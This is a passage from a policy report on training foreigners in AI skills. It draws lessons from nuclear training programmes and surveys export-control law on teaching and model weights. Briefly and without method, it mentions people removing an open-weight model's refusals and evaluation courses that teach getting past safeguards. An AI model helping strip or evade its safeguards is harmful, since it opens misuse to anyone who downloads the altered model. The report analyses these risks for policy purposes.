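The harms in the first two rows need the least skill, and a training agreement has the least influence over them. Once one person has removed a model's refusals and put the altered version online, everyone else needs only the first level of skill to use it, so a fraudster does not need to recruit a graduate of a government course.

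In the last row, trained people are useless to most outsiders and most valuable to those that have everything else. A criminal group that hired five engineers from a frontier company would still have nowhere to run a large model-training job. But the same five could be extremely valuable to a wealthy state that had built the data centres and lacked experienced people. China's EUV project, for example, had money, laboratories and second-hand parts before the veterans arrived.

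### How much risk does training add?

Claire Dennis and colleagues discuss two possible problems with sharing AI's benefits that are relevant to training. Sharing may be redundant, because the benefits would spread through the market anyway, or it may increase risks by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities. For any particular skill, the more serious one problem is, the less serious the other tends to be. If people can easily learn to fine-tune a model from free courses, a government programme that teaches it adds little benefit but also little danger. A placement that teaches something no manual contains could help both the trainee's country and people or states outside the agreement.

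Supporters of open training can therefore argue that most of the 49 people in the example should not count. If 80 percent of them would have learned the same skills elsewhere, the programme added only about ten skilled people to the outside world. A state that can afford to use frontier engineers can usually train its own, as China mostly did for DeepSeek. Refusing to teach may also make matters worse, because a student whom one country turns away can apply to another that is less careful about whom it trains, and the agreement's members then know less about who has the skill. The Russian survey suggests that contact with foreign colleagues and a decent income may make people less willing to work for hostile states, and a good training programme can provide both.

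People who want tighter limits can reply that the average matters less than what a few individuals could do. The National Academies, writing about Soviet weapons scientists, warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do great damage. Free courses and AI models may teach the ordinary skills, but long placements are meant to pass on tacit knowledge. Five experienced people might save a well-funded rival years, even if it would eventually have solved its problems without them, and some governments think a lead of a year or two in AI is very important. Teaching too much is also harder to correct than being too cautious, because a government can open its courses a year later but can't make people forget what they have learned.

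On the present evidence, the case for open training is much stronger at the first two levels, because the free alternatives are good and far more people would benefit than would meet a recruiter. The case for limits is strongest for long placements in teams that do large model-training runs, especially when well-equipped states outside the agreement are trying to hire. Because such placements are few, limiting them would do little harm to most lagging states.

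Evaluation is the hardest case because a course can't teach people to test a model's safeguards without also teaching them how to get past those safeguards. If an evaluator reports a weakness in a closed model, the developer can fix it, and the method soon loses its value to an outsider. With an open-weight model, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the method keeps working on them.

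## What nuclear training did to the spread of nuclear weapons

Governments have taught foreigners nuclear science since the 1950s, so researchers can check which of the students' countries later tried to build a bomb. Researchers still disagree about how the training affected the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because so few countries have ever tried to build them.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

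In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. Under this policy, which he called Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied small research reactors for experiments and teaching. The Soviet Union and several European states soon ran similar programmes. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) describes the export of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors as the most obvious excess of those early years.

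The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this combination into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms their right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and information.

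Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no minimum amount of training and rules out no civilian subject, including enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment concentrates the form of uranium that reactors burn, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can serve a power programme but can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. A government can therefore cite the treaty while it acquires most of what it needs for a weapon. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) gives Iran as the most recent example.

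Critics think the exchange was a mistake from the start. Hymans quotes one of them, Joseph Cirincione, on India's bomb: "We basically gave it to them." Defenders point to what recipients gained. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, US assistant secretary of state Ford (2018) credits the agency's projects with eradicating the tsetse fly in Senegal, raising Panama's rice yields by 50 percent and setting up a radiation treatment that helps about 450 cancer patients a year in Uruguay. The United States is the programme's largest donor and Ford took the examples from the agency's own records, so the figures may be too high, but most of these projects have nothing to do with bombs.

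### How a country gets nuclear help

The agency gives this help through its technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, expert advice, courses and fellowships abroad. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a project wins approval. A government sends the agency an idea in September. The agency's staff screen it during the autumn, the government refines it until the following March, and by July the staff decide whether to back it. In November a committee and then the agency's 35-member Board of Governors vote on the whole project, which lasts three to four years on average.

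Fellowships follow a separate process. A scientist applies to the agency, which selects candidates and asks a host country to take them. If the host is the United States, a State Department office accepts or rejects the request, a national laboratory finds a place at a suitable institute, and a consular officer decides on the visa, sometimes after a security check.

By the late 2000s the agency was awarding about 1,600 fellowships a year. Between 1958 and 2006 it provided 12,570 person-years of training, equivalent to about 257 people studying full time each year. This is small for a university system, but large for a single specialised field in countries that may have had only a few dozen nuclear scientists.

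Most of the money goes to uses that raise no proliferation concern. In 2007 the programme spent $93.3 million in 122 countries and territories. Of this, 28.3 percent went to human health, 12.8 percent to food and agriculture, and 3.6 percent to nuclear power. A category combining the nuclear fuel cycle (the production, use and disposal of reactor fuel) with three other subjects received 0.8 percent, or about $750,000.

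A state can receive help without joining the treaty, because the agency is older than the treaty and its statute makes every member eligible. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty, received about $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. The agency also does not exclude governments that other members distrust. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it.

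### Fuel-cycle projects and weapons programmes

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) asked whether help from the International Atomic Energy Agency made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They hypothesised that some of it would, because a government that already has trained people and suitable equipment can start a weapons programme more cheaply.

Their unit of analysis is the country-year, such as Brazil in 1978, and their data run from 1972 to 2000. They used logit models, which estimate the probability *p* of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a country seeks nuclear weapons. A logit model has the form

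log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *x*₁ might be the amount of fuel-cycle help a country has received and the other *x* terms describe other features of the country. Each extra unit of *x*₁ multiplies the odds of seeking weapons by e raised to the power *b*₁. If *b*₁ is zero, the help makes no difference.

Brown and Kaplow found that help related to the fuel cycle had a statistically significant effect, large enough to matter in practice. Direct aid from one government to another had no significant effect in their models. If they are right, the danger lies in a small part of the agency's work, and banning courses in radiotherapy or pest control would do almost nothing to stop the spread of weapons.

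Causation could also run the other way. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has good reason to apply for fuel-cycle projects, in which case the ambition explains the training. Researchers often try to rule this out by comparing help in one year with decisions in a later one. This works only if they know when a government made its decision, and governments hide such decisions, sometimes for years.

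The result for direct aid is slight evidence against reverse causation, because a government that wanted a bomb would presumably ask friendly states for help as well. But it might prefer the agency, which asks fewer political questions than a foreign government would, so reverse causation remains possible. A request for fuel-cycle training deserves a close look from whoever provides the training, whether the training makes a government want a bomb or the government asks for it because it already wants one.

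### Direct aid between governments

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concludes that civilian nuclear cooperation, even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This is the strongest statistical finding against open training, because it holds even when nobody teaches enrichment.

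In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig argues more narrowly that the spread of nuclear weapons is due to sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. On this view, a supplier can train reactor engineers with little worry as long as it withholds a short list of technologies.

Philipp Bleek's models support neither of them. According to Hymans, some of these models even show that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe the help could have had this effect and suspected that a factor missing from the models explained the result. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to accept it, partly because suppliers often fail to pass on the tacit knowledge that makes equipment useful.

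### Why power programmes rarely lead to bombs

Miller found that between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries with power reactors running or under construction never pursued nuclear weapons. Several of them, such as Japan, Finland and West Germany, were in dangerous regions. Of the 17 countries that did pursue weapons from 1954 onwards, only five had begun a power programme beforehand, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

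From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. Over twenty years, those rates would add up to about 10 percent and 4 percent. But countries that can afford power reactors also tend to have the industry they would need for weapons. When Miller took wealth and industrial capacity into account, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high for countries with a power programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

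Power programmes train people who could work on weapons, but Miller argues that they also create two political obstacles to proliferation. The first is that they attract attention. A country with a power programme buys equipment abroad and usually accepts inspections, so foreign intelligence agencies know where to look. By contrast, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. In 1983 the CIA had identified no weapons programme there and expected that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb.

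The other obstacle is dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Most of the rest would struggle to generate enough electricity if suppliers cut them off. Since 1978 the United States has required countries that import its nuclear technology to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same condition in 1992. A government that sought a bomb could therefore lose its electricity supply and damage its reputation.

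### How foreign ties can weaken a weapons programme

Hymans disputes the assumption that a recipient gains all the expertise a supplier provides. A weapons programme needs scientists who will spend years on secret work, and those scientists also care about their own careers. In terms Hymans borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, scientists who dislike a government's plans can leave (exit), object (voice) or do as they are told (loyalty). Training abroad makes exit easier because the scientists know foreign employers. It also makes voice safer because a government that needs people who could leave has to listen to them.

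Yugoslavia is a demanding test of this argument because it should have come close to building a weapon if foreign help reliably led to weapons. Its government, under Josip Broz Tito, had large nuclear ambitions and received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe at a time when suppliers imposed few controls. But its scientists became less willing to follow the regime's plans and more likely to argue or emigrate, which sped up the programme's collapse.

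One country cannot show how often this happens, and Hymans accepts that Atoms for Peace did help some states towards a bomb. But the argument reverses the usual view of emigration as a harm, because an engineer who moves abroad is as much a loss to a general who wanted that engineer for a weapon as to a health ministry that paid for the training.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Result |
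|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian nuclear cooperation, including the training of scientists | More likely to pursue and acquire weapons |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs and technology for enrichment or reprocessing | More likely to acquire weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow | Agency projects, 1972–2000 | Fuel-cycle projects made pursuit more likely; direct aid between governments had no significant effect |
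| Bleek | Civilian nuclear help | No support for Fuhrmann or Kroenig; sometimes less likely to acquire weapons |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | No clear effect on pursuit or acquisition |
| Hymans | Foreign help to one country, Yugoslavia | Weakened the nuclear programme |

Some of these results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Miller excludes research reactors, which countries use for training, and says that a test of nuclear know-how in general would be close to circular, since nobody can build a bomb without some. Power reactors could therefore pose a fairly low proliferation risk even if Fuhrmann is right about training. Fuhrmann's measure may be too broad, because it counts agreements even when little came of them. More than twenty countries in the data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor for that purpose.

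Fuhrmann does conflict with Brown and Kaplow over direct aid, though the periods their data cover may explain part of the difference. Brown and Kaplow's data start in 1972, after the freest years of Atoms for Peace, so they miss much of the aid that critics blame most. Suppliers also tightened their rules after India's nuclear test in 1974.

Another difficulty is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mostly used them to strengthen political relationships, while concern about proliferation explained very little. A country that a great power wants as a partner may also have a dangerous neighbour, which gives it a good reason to want nuclear weapons. If a model doesn't fully account for that threat, its estimate of the effect of training will include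 some of the effect of the threat.

Correcting for too much is also a mistake. Training works by increasing a country's number of nuclear scientists, so comparing only countries with the same number would hide the effect the researcher wants to find. Miller therefore leaves such variables out of the main models.

Above all, there are very few cases. Miller's percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes in some 6,200 country-years, and only four of those programmes began in countries with a power reactor running or under construction. Iran is one of the four, although its power programme was dormant when it began work on weapons. In the simplest of Miller's models, having a power programme multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7, which is close to statistical significance. Without Iran, the figure drops to about 2.1 and is far from significant.

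The classification of North Korea also affects the comparison of which countries succeed. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with nuclear power programmes acquired them, compared with three of the eight without. These figures count North Korea as having no power programme, although an American-led group began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped a year later. If that project counts as a power programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven, and nuclear power appears to help considerably.

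Because there is so little data, the most reliable finding is the one that several methods support. Kroenig's study and Brown and Kaplow's both single out technology close to the production of bomb material, and Miller agrees that attempts to acquire it provoke the harshest scrutiny. General scientific training may also spread weapons, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the effect is probably small compared with that of a country's industry.

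### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the most damaging student of nuclear technology, is not listed as a trainee in any of these datasets. A Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from a Belgian university, he took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in high-speed centrifuges. Khan visited the enrichment plant and translated technical documents about the newest designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon led a laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb.

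Pakistan had started its weapons programme in early 1972, before Khan began work in the Netherlands, so he gave a government already determined to build weapons a faster method. Khan's case is one of onward transfer through employment, like the move of ASML's engineers to Shenzhen. The Dutch government had not agreed to teach Pakistan anything, so limits on official training would not have applied to his case.

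Khan then passed the skills on again, through a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but never built a working enrichment plant, while Iran, which had more engineers, eventually did. Khan's help most benefited customers that already had skilled people.

### Reviews that saw only a title

For a long time, the United States funded nuclear training but mostly did not check each project for risks. GAO's 1997 audit, *IAEA's Technical Cooperation Program*, reports that American officials did not systematically review the agency's projects. The State Department then arranged for experts at the national nuclear laboratories to examine proposals.

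From 1998 to 2006 the experts reviewed 1,565 proposals, but the 2009 audit found that they had received only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97 percent. The agency kept each proposal confidential while working on it with the applicant, and details often arrived shortly before the vote, when changes were hard to make.

Requests for nuclear assistance can have misleading titles. In 2006 Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for help with a project called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor." The project was for the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. The agency's staff approved the proposal, and its board rejected it only after the United States and other members objected.

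The experts raised possible concerns about 43 of the 1,565 proposals, and the agency approved at least 34 of those. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the experts sometimes only wanted more information. But except for Arak, the State Department could not produce records of how it had responded to the concerns, so nobody could tell which approvals were sensible. The department had also cut its staff working on the agency and the treaty from 14 to five.

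Since 2004, the agency's own specialists have reviewed projects for weapons risks, but the agency would not tell GAO how many projects they had questioned. Clear warnings have not always stopped the agency's help. The board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict projects there until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted. In 2008 the board approved a study for a power plant in Syria while inspectors were still investigating an alleged secret reactor there.

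Nobody systematically tracked the fellows, also a gap in the fellowships, so the agency might never have known if one had joined a weapons laboratory. In 2007 it approved 48 fellows and visiting scientists from Cuba, 36 from Syria, 30 from Sudan and 12 from Iran, but its data did not show where they had studied. It had surveyed some former fellows in 2005, mainly to improve the programme and help them keep in touch with one another.

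The State Department told GAO that none of the projects in the countries it lists as sponsors of terrorism had been shown to help a weapons of mass destruction programme. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be sure. Both points are fair, since the record contains no proven case of such help but the reviewers were poorly placed to find one.

Some of this improved after the audit. GAO later recorded that the United States was getting fuller information earlier, and that the State Department had written formal rules on which fellows to accept. In 2011 the agency set up an online system to stay in contact with former fellows. Joining and updating details are voluntary, so the system is least likely to include the people an inspector would most want to find.

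### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record supports judging AI training by what it teaches. A course on using AI in clinics resembles a course on radiotherapy, while a long placement with a team that trains frontier models is closer to work on enrichment. Project titles would be as poor a guide to purpose in AI as they were at Arak, since a title like "computer vision for farm drones" would not reveal a military purpose.

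Hymans's argument may apply even more strongly to AI. Engineers with foreign contacts can leave a military project they dislike, and a good AI engineer has far more possible employers than a reactor physicist in Belgrade had. Miller's point about attention probably also applies, because foreign teachers who work with a ministry's engineers learn something about what the ministry is trying to build. A state that uses a secret team gives outsiders fewer chances to notice the project.

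The comparison is much weaker for materials. A nuclear physicist cannot make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to produce and possible to weigh. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its rough measure of the plutonium needed for a first bomb, and its inspectors can compare a plant's records with the material on site. It was safe enough to train thousands of nuclear scientists partly because inspectors were watching the material. In AI, someone who has learned to remove a model's refusals needs only a copy of an open-weight model and some rented chips, and copying the model leaves nothing missing from anyone's inventory. The developer also cannot take the copy back, whereas nuclear suppliers can stop deliveries of fuel.

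AI skills also have far more harmless uses than nuclear skills, and the same work often serves both harmless and harmful ones. Refusing to teach them is therefore more harmful, because a restriction would affect hospitals and schools as well as armies. Misuse is also harder to see. Enrichment plants are rare enough that a new one attracts attention, whereas thousands of companies fine-tune models every week. Researchers could count about 15 new nuclear weapons programmes because such programmes need unusual facilities, though they still disagree about Argentina. They would have much more trouble deciding in which year a country began to misuse AI.

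Compute is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. The largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make and which fill buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An inspector could in principle count them. But customers can rent chips from another country, the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, and adapting an existing model takes very few of them. The number of chips needed to train a given model also keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 46 in three years. Counting chips could therefore help to control who builds the most advanced models, but each year it would become a less reliable guide to who can reproduce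 older ones.

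## Laws that restrict teaching and technical help

Governments cannot measure what a person knows, so those that want to control knowledge regulate its transfer. American nuclear engineers, for example, need authorisation to help many foreign reactor programmes. Most of the laws that might apply to AI similarly list sensitive technologies and restrict who may explain them to whom.

### The American "deemed export" rule

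The US regulation reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* treats any release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. An American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in Texas has therefore exported it, just as if it had sent the design to Shanghai. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

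The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the deemed export rule. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply the rule to students, tourists and sailors, but not to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. If an Indian citizen becomes British, BIS treats later releases of technology to that person as exports to the United Kingdom, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship.

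The bureau's predecessor, BXA, justified the rule by arguing that people disclose sensitive know-how most effectively when they work side by side, which fits the experience of Collins's laser builders. According to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), an older version of the rule also covered the use abroad of personal knowledge or experience gained in the United States. Read literally, that included most of what a returning engineer does at work. BIS dropped the clause in 2016, and a release now requires an inspection or a conversation that reveals the technology.

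Three exclusions protect most university teaching. They cover published information, what students learn in courses from the university's catalogue, and the results of fundamental research. BIS counts research as fundamental if the researchers intend to publish the results, even if no journal accepts them.

For AI, the list of controlled technologies matters as much as the exclusions. It covers advanced chips and some encryption, but not the general skill of training or adapting a model. A company therefore usually needs no licence to teach foreign engineers to fine-tune a speech model, even when the lesson is private.

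### The control on model weights

The list did briefly include some AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 for model weights (a model's parameters). The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each better open model would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the entry covered.

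Progress in software would also have weakened it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ by November 2026.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that the weights entry had "effectively been removed", but the announcement was a press release and did not repeal the regulation. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Another firm, Pillsbury, then warned exporters that the original rule was still legally in effect.

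BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American law now limits Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad, in Malaysia for example, more than it limits their engineers' ability to learn how to use them.

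### Three weeks without Fable

AI models can also teach, and the US government has tried to control who uses them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

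Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China. The order lasted less than three weeks. Commerce lifted it after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to report malicious activity, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

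It is far from clear that the law allows Commerce to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send questions and receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce could reply that rivals copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. But that also takes a lot of work, and the rule for object code suggests that the mere possibility of copying does not make access an export.

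*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a narrower theory, under which an individual answer from a model could count as technology if it contains the information someone needs to build a controlled product. This would treat a model like a human lecturer, who might need a licence to give a foreign student the same unpublished explanation. The theory would not justify a ban that also covered answers such as help with a cover letter. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

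### What Americans may do abroad

A separate rule applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies anywhere in the world. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids them to "support" certain activities without a licence. These include work involving chemical and biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives and missiles in many countries, and military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the activity.

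This rule is broader than the deemed-export rule because no controlled technology has to change hands. An American who uses a public textbook to teach missile designers in one of the restricted countries could still break it. The rule depends on what the teacher knows about the client, so adapting a language model for a Chinese bank is lawful, while doing the same work for a Chinese military-intelligence agency requires a licence, which BIS refuses by default. In May 2025, BIS also issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists this guidance among the measures that accompanied BIS's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule.

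In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed extending the limits to ordinary military and intelligence users, but the regulation in force in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence. An American who taught an army's logistics unit to forecast demand for spare parts would therefore probably fall outside this rule, though sanctions or arms-export law might apply.

### A doctoral student joins a model-training project

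A Chinese citizen who plans to start a doctorate at an American university and join a group training an open-weight language model on 1,000 chips first needs a visa. Since June 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. The student in this example has no such ties.

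| What happens | Position under the export rules |
|---|---|
| The student takes a course on neural networks from the university's catalogue | Outside the rules |
| The group shares a draft paper that it plans to publish | Outside the rules |
| The student repairs a failing training run, and the group intends to publish the code and results | Outside the rules, as fundamental research |
| A chip maker gives the group confidential design information | Inside the rules; the student needs a licence if the list controls that information for China |
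| A sponsor insists on approving papers or bars some nationalities from the team | The project loses the exclusion, so the university has to check its technology against the list |
| The student passes controlled information to an Iranian colleague | A "deemed re-export", which may need a licence of its own |
| The student spends a summer at a frontier developer, working on unpublished training code | Inside the rules, but probably no licence, because the list has no entry for general model-training code |

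People often misunderstand the fourth row. The exclusion protects what comes out of fundamental research, but BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* notes that it does not protect controlled technology released to researchers so that they can do the work. The fifth row can also surprise people, because a sponsor that excludes foreigners as a precaution can bring the whole project under export control, as Berkeley Lab warns its staff. A general veto over publication also puts the exclusion at risk, but a short check for patentable inventions does not.

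A student can spend five years learning to fix failing training runs without anyone needing a licence, as long as the research group intends to publish its results. This gives universities a reason to publish openly, because it lets them teach anyone without a licence.

If the company later hires the graduate, it will probably have to certify on the visa form whether the job requires an export licence. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes this step for foreign researchers. If the graduate goes home, the rule offers little further control, because each release already counted as an export to China.

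### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's export-control law, Regulation 2021/821, covers technical assistance, which it defines to include instruction, advice, training and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills", by telephone or in person. The law applies when someone in the EU helps a person in another country, when an EU resident travels abroad to help, and when a foreign resident comes to the EU temporarily to learn.

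But a licence is needed only for help with items on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Even then, the teacher needs one only if they know, or the authorities have told them, that the item may serve a purpose such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. Public information and basic scientific research are exempt. The list includes some advanced electronics but, as of its 2025 update, no general-purpose AI models. A German engineer can therefore teach model training in Jakarta without a licence, unless the engineer learns, for example, that the class is working on missile guidance.

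Britain vets many foreign postgraduates through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007. They need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. Applicants describe their planned research, and officials judge whether it could help a weapons programme. The government extended the scheme to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to visiting researchers in 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

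Research degrees in computer science and AI are on the British list of subjects, so the doctoral student with the 1,000 chips would need a certificate to study in Edinburgh, even for research that would later be public. The Guardian reported in 2023 that the scheme had refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. The scheme's wider scope explains some of the increase. Vetting the person lets officials consider facts that a list of technologies doesn't cover, such as a scholarship from a military university, but rejected applicants often can't tell why they failed.

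Australia moved closer to the American approach in 2024. Its amended Defence Trade Controls Act makes it an offence to give a foreign person inside Australia technology on the defence and strategic goods list without a permit. Other new offences cover passing such technology on abroad and providing certain military services to foreigners. The law took effect that September, and its penalties applied from March 2025. It exempts fundamental research and citizens of 25 listed countries, and has separate exceptions for Britain and the United States. Ordinary AI courses are again mostly unrestricted, because general skill in model training is not on the list.

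### China's limits on technology and travel

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of technologies that its companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Its regulations count technical services and cooperation as exports. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to those that need a licence, including speech recognition for human-computer interfaces and systems that recommend content to individual users. A Chinese engineer who helped a foreign company build such a system could need a licence. The catalogue has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of capable models, which is the largest channel for transferring AI technology abroad.

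China's government has also begun to restrict travel abroad. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow it to stop citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such terms are easy to define vaguely and adjust.

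Bloomberg reported that, since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, by late September Chinese officials had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Korean outlet iNews24 notes that China had long placed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and the staff of state companies. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits affect. Officials' concern about losing talent reportedly grew after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced it to undo.

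The travel limits conflict somewhat with China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries. If China's best engineers can't easily travel abroad, foreigners will have to learn from them in China or learn from someone else.

### The Security Council's teaching bans

The UN Security Council has restricted teaching by nationality twice. Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, "calls upon" states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or to missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It does not list the disciplines. "Calls upon" is weaker than "decides", the Council's usual term for a binding obligation.

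The resolution lapsed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. It came back into force in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring sanctions. Russia and China reject that step as invalid, so China would probably not regard the resolution as a reason to turn away students from Iran, which has signed the Shanghai agreement on AI cooperation.

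Resolution 2270, from March 2016, is stricter. It requires every state to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans, on its territory or by its citizens abroad, in disciplines that could contribute to the country's nuclear or missile programmes. Its examples include advanced physics, nuclear and aerospace engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". In November 2016, Resolution 2321 added advanced materials science and four kinds of advanced engineering. It also suspended most scientific cooperation with people officially sponsored by North Korea, with an exception for medical exchanges.

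Neither resolution mentions AI. A doctorate in large-scale model training very probably falls within the North Korean ban, because the skill of running a computation across thousands of chips is also used to simulate weapons. Whether the Iranian resolution applies depends more on the particular course. It would cover teaching an Iranian student to model gas flow in a centrifuge, but probably not a general class on language models. Neither resolution plausibly covers teaching a nurse to check a chatbot's answers.

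States have complied unevenly. Before the 2016 ban, a UN-affiliated centre in India taught space science to North Koreans for years. The UN's expert panel on North Korea identified one of the centre's former students as an official of the country's space programme who was under UN sanctions. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim describes joint work between North Korean and Chinese AI researchers, which suggests that useful contact continued after the ban. North Koreans also take remote programming jobs under false names, so foreign employers may unknowingly train them. Since Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, the UN has had no expert body to investigate such cases, although eleven countries have set up their own monitoring team.

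The Netherlands applied the resolution on Iran too broadly, barring Iranian nationals from certain master's courses and nuclear sites. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this was unjustified discrimination because the government had not shown good enough reason to single out all Iranians.

### Costs and the security case

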